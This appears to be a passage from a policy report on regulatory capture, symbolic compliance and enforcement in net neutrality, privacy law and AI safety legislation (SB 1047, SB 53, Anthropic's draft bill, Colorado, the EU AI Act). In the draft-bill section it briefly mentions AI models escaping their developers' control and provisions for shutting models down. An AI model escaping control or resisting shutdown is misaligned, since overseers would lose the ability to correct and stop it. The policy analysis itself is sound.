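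Most of these accounts make the people who give them look good. Ammori organised the letter that he says changed minds in Washington. Fred Wilson, the investor who writes AVC, had money in the start-ups he praised. FCC officials had reason to say that Wheeler had made up his own mind, because Republicans were accusing Obama of taking over an independent agency. When Senator Ron Johnson later made that charge in a report, Free Press' *Commissioner Pai's Latest Attack on Net Neutrality* answered it by pointing to the 4 million public comments. Kimmelman's account deserves more weight than the others, since he admits that his own side could not get the votes.

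The order of events also helps to show how much credit each group deserves. In the weeks after Wheeler announced his plan, activists filled the FCC's phone lines, the companies published their letter, and two Democratic commissioners, whose votes he needed, expressed doubts. His formal proposal of 15 May kept the plan but asked for comments on Title II. Over the summer he heard from the start-ups, and the Democratic leaders in both houses of Congress promised to back strong rules.

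By September FCC staff were looking for a way to use part of Title II. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had suggested applying Title II to an access provider's dealings with websites but not with subscribers. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", had offered similar plans. In late October the press learned that Wheeler was considering several of these hybrids. On 6 November a senior White House adviser told him that Obama was about to call for full Title II. Obama did so four days later, and Wheeler signalled in January that he would adopt it.

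The pressure of the spring and summer probably moved Wheeler from weak rules to a partial use of Title II, and Obama then moved him the rest of the way. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC lawyer, similarly told Vice that Obama "sealed the deal" on an outcome that had already become likely. The decision was easier because share prices did not collapse after Obama's statement, and because Verizon's finance chief said in December that the prospect of Title II did not affect how the company invested, though he later qualified the remark.

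This sequence does not separate the executives' influence from the public's, because both groups pressed Wheeler during the same months and often worked together. For example, Ammori supplied facts for John Oliver's television segment. Faris and colleagues called the mass mobilisation decisive, but the start-ups' unity was also new. Kimmelman's Senate count is the best evidence that public support alone would not have produced full Title II.

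### The 2017 repeal

Donald Trump's victory in 2016 gave Republicans control of the FCC. Ajit Pai, a commissioner who had voted against the 2015 rules, became chairman and proposed to repeal them. Public opinion still favoured the rules, and the FCC received over five times as many comments as in 2014. In December 2017 the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to repeal the rules, and the courts later largely upheld the decision.

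New York Attorney General Letitia James published her findings on the fake comments in May 2021. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that she found about 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign by the largest broadband companies accounted for roughly 8.5 million of the fakes. Another 9.3 million or so supported net neutrality under invented identities, and a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of those.

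The industry's campaign was more elaborate. Its trade group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on it, according to WNKY's *NY AG*, and the campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how part of the money was spent. The trade group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California to find people who opposed the rules and get their consent to send comments in their names. The firm reported more than 1.5 million such people, but none had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its work on an earlier campaign.

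James found that the organisers had ignored warning signs. She found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud and did not accuse them of breaking New York law. Three other firms that supplied 5.4 million comments, nearly all of them fraudulent, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. Law&Crime reported on an email in which an industry executive wanted Pai to cite the number of supportive comments. The industry evidently believed the count would be useful as political cover, even with a chairman who already agreed with its position.

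The campaigners had also lost their loudest corporate ally. In *Net Neutrality and the Battle for the Open Internet*, Kimball (2022) describes Netflix as the most outspoken large company in 2014 and 2015. Its films had been stalling on Comcast's network, and it had reluctantly paid Comcast for a better connection. By the end of his account, Netflix was working happily with Comcast and had effectively abandoned the fight. Kimball's explanation is that net neutrality had helped Netflix grow, and once it was big enough, its interests came closer to those of the access providers. Google, Netflix and other platforms did join a day of online protest in July 2017, but unlike a new company, they could afford to pay access providers if they had to.

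Campaigners had some warning of this in 2010, when Google and Verizon agreed on a compromise framework and the FCC based its rules on it that December. Kimball notes that the public was not represented in those talks, and that officials then treated advocates who wanted stronger rules as extremists.

| | 2010 | 2014–2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC majority | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
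| White House | Had promised net neutrality but had other priorities | Backed Title II after the midterms | Supported repeal |
| Large platforms | Google made a deal with Verizon | Signed one joint letter; Netflix was outspoken | Joined a protest; Netflix had largely moved on |
| Public campaign | Much smaller | About 4 million comments | More than 22 million comments, about 18 million of them fake |
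| Result | Rules without Title II | Rules under Title II | Repeal |

A Democratic majority produced weak rules in 2010 and strong ones in 2015, so control of the commission was not enough to secure strong rules. It was probably necessary, since the Republican commissioners opposed the rules in all three rounds. Public pressure had the best chance of changing the outcome in 2014, when the chairman was undecided. Pai had already made up his mind before the 2017 repeal.

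The comparison cannot show whether the start-ups or the public mattered more in 2015, because both were involved. It also cannot isolate the effect of Netflix's retreat in 2017, because the White House and the commission had turned against the rules as well. Stronger protest from the platforms would probably not have changed Pai's vote, but it might have made Congress more willing to intervene.

Kimmelman had told Holt in 2015 that a new FCC majority might read Title II differently. He advised building a coalition that could defend the rules for years, and he worried most about the Senate, where thinly populated states have as many votes as large ones. Public Knowledge had therefore worked with small telecommunications firms that had influence in rural states. He also advised campaigners to treat every corporate alliance as temporary, because a company that wants a rule this year may sign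 a favourable deal with the other side two years later.

### Two California bills

AI safety laws regulate AI developers, so a developer's support for one may depend on what the law would cost the developer. Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener provide a test of this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

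| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than $100 million and a very large amount of computing to train | Mainly those training models on a similar scale with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; be able to shut a model down; hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; report serious incidents |
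| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | No general ban |
| Penalties | The attorney general could sue over harm, for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

The important difference is that SB 1047 included a duty of care. If someone had used a model to cause a disaster, the bill would have let the state argue in court that the developer had not been careful enough. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer for failing to publish its framework, breaking its own promises or hiding an incident, but the developer largely decides what to promise in the framework. Both bills protected employees who report dangers.

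OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic objected to an early version and asked for changes. After Wiener accepted several of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported the bill. Newsom objected that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and reporting. Wiener based SB 53 on their advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta spoke politely about the law after Newsom signed it.

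The bill with more company support passed, but this may not be a success for the insider's method. The companies changed their position after Wiener had removed the duty of care, and several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Newsom might also have vetoed any bill with SB 1047's liability rules, whatever Anthropic thought of it. The episode does suggest what the campaigners gave up for company support. SB 53 is much stronger on answers than on sanctions, both of which are elements of Kun's definition of accountability.

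### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has probably been the safety campaigners' most useful ally among the large developers. In October 2026 many of the campaigners fell out with the company over a draft federal bill it had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and would have to report any imminent danger to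 the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would override much the same state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft offered less in return. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators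 or define a safe model without a new act of Congress.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, objected most to the provisions on stopping a model. The draft would require a court to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies and on models that escape control.

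Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a partial translation of the company's published proposals, which it had shared with a few congressional offices. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down. He defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse and said the thresholds for harm came from California law. In December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

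Cimino's defence of the thresholds is weaker than it sounds. SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, but Anthropic's draft would also use them to limit when the government could stop a model. His argument on liability is stronger, because the draft would still let injured people sue under state common law.

Cimino had compared the power to stop a model with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejected the comparison in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He argued that some AI accidents might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend its decision afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse such a power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business first.

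A month later, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

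The signatories are an unusual coalition. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares have warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while Guillaume Verdon is known for urging faster development. Some, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, help run other AI companies. They could agree about Anthropic because the statement proposes no law. A campaign for a particular bill would probably lose some of these signatories.

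Anthropic has not dropped out as Netflix did, and it still says it wants federal rules. But it now has public shareholders and a draft that its former allies dislike, so Kimmelman's advice about temporary alliances seems to apply. Campaigners could still use its support for a particular clause, such as the one on security, without letting the company decide what the whole bill should require.

Developers may also be wary of cooperating with one another on safety. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In September 2026 AI developers faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow development. Some campaigners want a slowdown, but even an unsuccessful suit could make companies afraid to discuss one. A law requiring every developer to meet the same conditions would carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement.

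### Election money

AI companies and their investors have also tried to choose the officials who will decide on AI rules, largely through super PACs. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Public First, whose donors include Anthropic, spent on the other side.

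The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this on one race, in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. He lost in June, which other politicians may take as a warning. But both sides spent heavily, so his defeat does not show how much the industry's money mattered. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

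Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Only 5 per cent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The network had also passed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a campaign finance watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules. In his Intercept analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Matt Sledge connected the change of tactics with a backlash in both parties.

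Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the industry's super PACs lost their largest general election bet in November, and that most of the Republicans they backed lost too. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly across the country, so many of these candidates might have lost even if AI companies had stayed out of their races. Leading the Future reported $34 million in cash before the vote, and it can spend whatever is left in the next primaries.

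## The view that companies write the law and define compliance

Some scholars and campaigners think that campaigners often start to lose when a law passes, or even before, because of two separate problems. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the law or the regulator meant to restrain it, for instance by supplying the text of a bill. Symbolic compliance comes after enactment, when companies set up policies, offices and audits that formally satisfy the law without changing what they do. It can follow even a strict law that industry had no part in writing.

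### Who wrote the state privacy laws

As federal privacy bills kept failing, companies turned to the states. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, published a study of their methods, *Laboratories of Capture*, by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland. It examines lobbying disclosures, hearing testimony and bill text from Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Alaska, Utah, Montana and Maine.

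They found the same five tactics repeatedly. Lobbyists draft a bill or its main clauses. If a legislator has already written a stronger one, they propose "technical" amendments that narrow its definitions or add exemptions. When a strong bill gains support anyway, weaker rival bills appear, which divide its supporters and take up legislative staff's time. Company-funded trade associations and think tanks testify in the companies' place. Local businesses repeat the national lobbyists' arguments, which makes those arguments easier for a state legislator to accept.

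Companies usually wanted a law like Virginia's, which lets people opt out of some uses of their data but puts few limits on what companies collect. The law defines sensitive data narrowly and exempts many organisations. It has no private right of action, so only the attorney general can enforce it and injured people cannot sue under it themselves.

An early version appeared in Washington in 2019, in a bill that borrowed from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Microsoft's president called legislators to win their support, and one of the company's policy directors crossed out sections he disliked in the final draft. The attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out. The bill failed, though Zeng and colleagues think it prepared the way for Virginia's.

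In 2021 a lobbyist working for Amazon wrote the Virginia bill and gave it to its sponsor, state senator David Marsden. At a hearing, Marsden introduced a speaker from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as an expert "not advocating for any position or any industry". Marsden said the group had some corporate funding, but he did not mention that Amazon was a funder and had referred him to the group. The bill passed within weeks, and industry lobbyists then promoted it in other states.

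Montana resisted some of the industry's demands on its privacy bill in 2023. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, based the bill on Connecticut's law, which was somewhat stronger than Virginia's. Andrew Kingman represented the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. He praised the draft in public but privately urged Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut approach. Three months later, Kingman supported that approach in Maryland. Zolnikov resented the suggestion that Montanans deserved less protection than people elsewhere and refused the largest changes.

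This was a modest victory, because Zeng and colleagues treat Connecticut's own law as a case of capture. The first bill, in 2020, included a private right of action, but the version that passed in 2022 did not. Its sponsor had negotiated the text with Kingman, and Consumer Reports supported it only to prevent something weaker.

Two privacy bills competed in Maine's 2024 session. Representative Maggie O'Neil's bill would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide a service, and would have let people sue. Lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter helped draft Senator Lisa Keim's rival bill, which followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws. Neither passed, so the industry stopped O'Neil's bill without getting the law it wanted.

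| State | What the lobbying records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2019 | Amazon spent $2.3 million, up 547 per cent in a year; Microsoft spent just over $1 million, up from about $389,000 | Bill failed |
| Virginia, 2021 | Amazon spent about $320,000 over two years, including $144,000 on the firm of the lobbyist who wrote the bill | Industry's bill passed |
| Montana, 2023 | Google spent $39,411 and the trade group TechNet $30,144, both up from nothing; Microsoft spent $40,000 and Meta $26,000 | Stronger bill passed |
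| Maine, 2024 | Kingman's coalition spent $44,217 and Meta $20,400; O'Neil's bill drew 256 lobbying reports, more than the state budget | Both bills failed |

### What the lobbying records cannot prove

Of the seven states, only Maine's records link spending to particular bills, and Utah does not publish lobbyists' spending at all. Elsewhere the researchers compared a company's total spending before and after a privacy bill appeared, but companies lobby on many subjects at once. Amazon, for example, was also building a second headquarters in Virginia in those years. Some increases look large only because spending started so low. Microsoft's spending in Montana rose by 19,000 per cent, from roughly $200.

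Even perfect records would not show how the law would have read without the lobbying. The evidence about authorship is better because it identifies who wrote the text. Amazon's lobbyist drafted the Virginia bill, and Utah's sponsor openly credited business interests and worked on the text with a lobbyist from Kingman's coalition. The researchers' account of motives is less secure. They count it as an industry success when a weak law passes and also when a strong bill fails, as in Alaska and Maine, so few outcomes could count against their account.

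The industry has two main defences. The first is that legislators need technical help. Many statehouses have part-time members and short sessions, and a single aide may have to analyse hundreds of bills. Zolnikov himself said that Montana's legislators had only weeks to consider laws that national lobbyists spend years shaping. Kingman's coalition presents itself as an adviser that has learned from other states' mistakes. Legislators do need help, but that does not explain why it should come from the companies that the law will restrict.

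The other defence is that businesses need uniform rules. Kingman told Maine's legislators that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly a quarter of Americans, and that a very different law would isolate the state's economy. His different advice to Montana and Maryland weakens this argument, and a strict law could be just as uniform as a lenient one. But some businesses that repeated the argument had their own reasons to oppose O'Neil's bill. Its opponents included the clothing company L.L. Bean, local banks and car dealers, and some of them objected to the private right of action, which would have exposed them to lawsuits too.

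Zeng and colleagues want legislatures to disclose who supplied the text of each bill and to hire technical staff. They advise advocates to agree on a single model bill with a few non-negotiable provisions, and to offer legislators the briefings that lobbyists now provide. Advocates would then be doing much of what Kingman does, but openly.

AI companies already supply bill text to Congress. Anthropic shared its draft privately until Politico published it. OpenAI instead published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Publication allowed Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, to examine it provision by provision just over two weeks later in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that publishes its proposal may still get what it wants, but its critics can respond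 before legislators settle on the wording.

### How companies define what obeying the law means

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed the main theory of symbolic compliance by studying American civil rights law. She called the process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up shaping it from within. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains Edelman's theory and then applies it to privacy.

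The process starts with a vague law, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work without defining it. Personnel managers and company lawyers then have to decide what the law requires, and they tend to see their task as avoiding lawsuits rather than ending discrimination. They write policies, appoint diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other companies copy them. An employee who suffers discrimination then complains to the company's own staff, who decide what the law means in her case. If she sues, the company points to its complaint procedure as evidence that it is fair.

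Judges complete the process in stages. At first they mention that an employer has a policy or a complaint procedure. Later they treat it as evidence that no discrimination took place, and eventually some accept its existence as sufficient proof. The Supreme Court encouraged this. In 1986 it ruled that a complaint procedure does not automatically protect an employer, but suggested that a better one would have helped the employer in that case. In 1998 it created a defence for employers that take reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably failed to use their procedures. A company can therefore benefit in court from a complaint office that rejects nearly every complaint, unless the judge looks closely at how the office works.

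Ari Waldman, a law professor, thinks privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and sellers of compliance software. The GDPR requires "privacy by design" with little detail on what this involves, and the FTC tells companies to give "adequate" notice without defining the term. Privacy staff decide what these requirements mean in practice. Many of them interpret "risk" as the company's risk of a fine or a scandal, although in the GDPR it means the risk to the people whose data the company holds. One corporate lawyer told Waldman that many of the risk programmes he had seen worked this way.

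A settlement helped make privacy officers a legal requirement. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of misleading users of its social network, Buzz. *The New Privacy Law* (Waldman, 2021) describes the resulting order as the first hint of a new approach in America. Google had to appoint privacy staff, analyse the risks of new products, train employees and have its privacy programme assessed every two years. Later bills in Congress and the states contained sixteen kinds of internal office, programme or procedure. One federal bill would have let companies comply by following rules written by a professional standards body.

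Assessments work in a similar way. The GDPR requires a company to assess any use of data that poses a high risk to people's rights. Waldman argues that the completed assessment can protect the company from liability even if it goes ahead with the risky use. In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, he argues that consent screens affect the public as well as regulators, because people who click through them every day come to think that privacy law consists of managing their own settings. Legislators share the habit, which helps explain why nearly all the recent bills look alike.

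The theory has stronger support in employment law, where Edelman could follow court decisions over decades. Waldman accepts that the process is incomplete in privacy. Much of his evidence that officials accept these procedures comes from laws and settlements that require them, and fewer judges have yet had to decide whether the procedures are enough. His interviews show how some professionals think, but not whether companies with elaborate privacy programmes collect less data than those without.

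### When internal procedures change conduct

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Waldman discusses, give a more hopeful account. They interviewed nine leading privacy officers at multinational companies and found that the officers used gaps in the law to write a kind of "company law" of privacy. Many of the officers thought about what users would trust a company to do.

Waldman agrees that many companies take their privacy offices seriously. He also sees an advantage in the focus on corporate risk. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue, which gives a privacy officer a good reason to demand the attention of executives who would otherwise ignore her. But his earlier research suggests that her influence can be limited. The engineers he interviewed often made privacy decisions as they went along and put speed and efficiency first, whatever the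 privacy office had written.

Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview privacy officers with strong reputations, so their interviews probably show what a good programme can achieve, not what a typical one does. Both accounts suggest that a privacy officer needs a credible threat of penalties for the company and some control over how engineers design products. A law that only requires companies to appoint an officer doesn't guarantee either the threat or the control.

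Another way to judge a procedure is to ask what it lets the affected person do. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 documents on AI policy from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They checked whether a person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected. North Carolina requires its agencies to keep track of the AI systems they use. It also tells them to notify people whom AI may affect, but says that this creates no enforceable right.

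The researchers warn that such measures could win public trust before anyone can use them to object. This remains a prediction, and North Carolina has set dates for adding the missing protections. The researchers also cite research on New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software, which found that the audits established a procedure but left remedies to other laws.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

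In 2024 Colorado passed a law covering developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. The state never enforced it. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new provisions, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the main provisions of the 2024 law that legislators removed.

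| Clause | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies, with rules for dividing fault between developer and deployer |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a risk programme | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Deployers must carry them out | Removed |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Removed; companies must keep records for three years |
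| Technical documents | Developers must inform deployers about a system's uses and limits | Kept in similar form |
| Notice | Deployers must tell people that they use AI and explain adverse decisions | Kept; the explanation is due within 30 days |
| Correction and review | People can correct their data and appeal to a human where feasible | People can correct their data and request "meaningful human review" |
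| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

In the earlier example, a bank's model rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood. Under the 2024 Act, the attorney general could have asked whether the bank and the developer had tried to prevent this. Under the replacement, a rejected applicant can learn that the bank used AI and ask a person to review the decision. She can also correct a wrong income figure, but the bank has no general duty under this law to find out whether its model treats the neighbourhood unfairly. She could still sue under older discrimination laws if she somehow learned about the pattern.

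EPIC regards the removed clauses as important protections. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world results. That description fits the new rights, which take effect when a person receives a bad decision, but not the removal of the duty of care, which also addressed a real-world result, discrimination.

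Under Edelman's theory, the comparison is more complicated, because risk programmes and impact assessments are the kind of paperwork that companies can turn into symbols. The 2024 Act even presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the listed procedures, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The replacement better meets the three criteria of Gaikwad and colleagues, since it gives people notice, a way to challenge a decision and a way to correct errors in the data. But people must rely on the attorney general to enforce these rights, and many industries are exempt.

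It is also doubtful that Colorado was captured the way Virginia was. Industry had criticised the 2024 Act from the start, and efforts to amend it in 2025 failed. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced the replacement four days later and passed it by 34–1 and 57–6. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). Pressure from the lawsuit and the federal government explains the timing better than a lobbyist's draft would, though companies may also have influenced the wording.

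### Europe's changes to its AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. In July 2026, just before many of these duties were due to begin, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act.

According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, duties on systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, start 16 months later than planned, in December 2027. Duties on AI in regulated products, such as machinery, start a year late, in August 2028. The amendment kept the duties already in force but softened at least one.

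That duty required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. Companies now have to take measures to support staff in learning about AI. The new version is much harder to break, since a company could comply by offering a short course without checking whether anyone had learned from it.

The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is part of the test for whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the company that supplies the system determines that purpose. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count. The change sensibly excludes harmless features, but it also makes the classification depend more on how the company describes its product.

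Smaller changes also reduce companies' obligations. When a company decides that a system on the list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk, it must still register the system and document its reasoning, but it can supply less information to the public database. More firms can use a simplified quality management system. The Commission can also suspend some duties where other EU product laws give the same protection.

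The official explanation is that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards and national authorities were late in setting up compliance checks, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing how. This is plausible, but it also shows how much depends on the standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have obeyed the Act. Private organisations write the standards, and company engineers sit on their committees. Much of the law's practical meaning will therefore come from outside the legislature, as Edelman's theory predicts.

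The text gives consultations with "stakeholders" as a reason for several changes without saying who they were, so it doesn't show how much companies influenced them. Parts of the amendment went against the industry's interests. It bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, also cover general-purpose systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Campaigners who want to keep the delayed duties will have to defend them until they take effect in 2027 and 2028. Colorado's experience suggests that opponents can use such a delay to get a law replaced.

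### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

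The accord therefore contains most of the structures that Edelman and Waldman warn about, but no law backs them. An outside auditor may find problems that a company's staff have missed or kept quiet about, and directors may act on the findings to protect their investors. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can look for a more lenient one next time. Google's privacy assessments under the 2011 order had a similar weakness, though the FTC could take Google to court for breaking the order. Under Kun's definition of accountability, the accord provides some answers but no outside sanction.

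The public may not see many of the answers either. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for testing advanced models before release, and only selected companies could read it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, made safety reporting a legal duty for the largest developers in July. Governor JB Pritzker said he signed that law because many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

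A voluntary agreement can be a first step towards a law. President Biden's administration collected safety promises from 15 AI companies in 2023 and built an executive order on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Trump later rescinded the order. His administration is considering whether to make the new accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Campaigners could use that opening to ask for government-selected auditors, published findings and penalties for ignoring them. If officials instead write into law whatever controls and audits the companies have by then, the companies will have defined compliance themselves.

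## The view that enforcement and lawsuits create responsibility

Litigators and enforcement officials mostly accept that companies will interpret a law to suit themselves. They think a duty binds a company only when someone outside it can act on a breach, has a reason to do so, and can make the company lose more than it gained. A coalition that shares this view will worry less about a bill's definitions and more about who may enforce it.

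### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser settings come close to a controlled test of this claim. Each adds a short line to every request the browser sends to a website, indicating that the user objects to tracking or to the sale of personal data. Neither signal can technically prevent a site from tracking users or selling their data.

Researchers built a prototype of the first, Do Not Track, in 2009, and FTC staff endorsed the idea the next year. Firefox added the setting in 2011, and the other main browsers followed. In 2012 the advertising industry promised to honour it. No law required this, so advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups had to negotiate the details at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. They could not agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default, advertisers said they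 did not have to honour a choice the user had not made. California passed a law in 2013 that only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and many disclosed that they ignored it. The consortium closed its working group in 2019, and Firefox dropped the setting in 2025.

A group of technologists, publishers and privacy organisations released the second signal, Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. By then, regulations under California's 2018 privacy act required companies to treat such a signal as a valid request to stop selling the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 in a case that also involved opt-out signals. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to let users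 send such a signal.

The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control has a narrower meaning than Do Not Track, and its designers had watched the older signal fail. But the narrower meaning came from the statute, which settled the question the consortium could not. Legal force has not produced full compliance. Researchers led by Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University tested thousands of websites in 2023 and 2024 and found that fewer than half of those that should have honoured the signal did so fully. A settlement of about a million dollars is a small cost for a national retailer, and most sites have never faced an investigation.

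### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2009 Facebook changed its settings and made public some information that users had kept private, such as their lists of friends. EPIC and nine other groups complained to the FTC that month. Two years later the agency accused Facebook of deceiving its users, and the company accepted a 20-year consent order, a binding settlement. Facebook had to obtain users' consent before overriding their settings, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, though it can fine one for breaking an order.

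The outside assessor approved Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. After newspapers exposed the affair in 2018, the FTC investigated, and in July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty, far larger than any it had previously imposed for privacy violations. The new order also created a privacy committee on the board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally.

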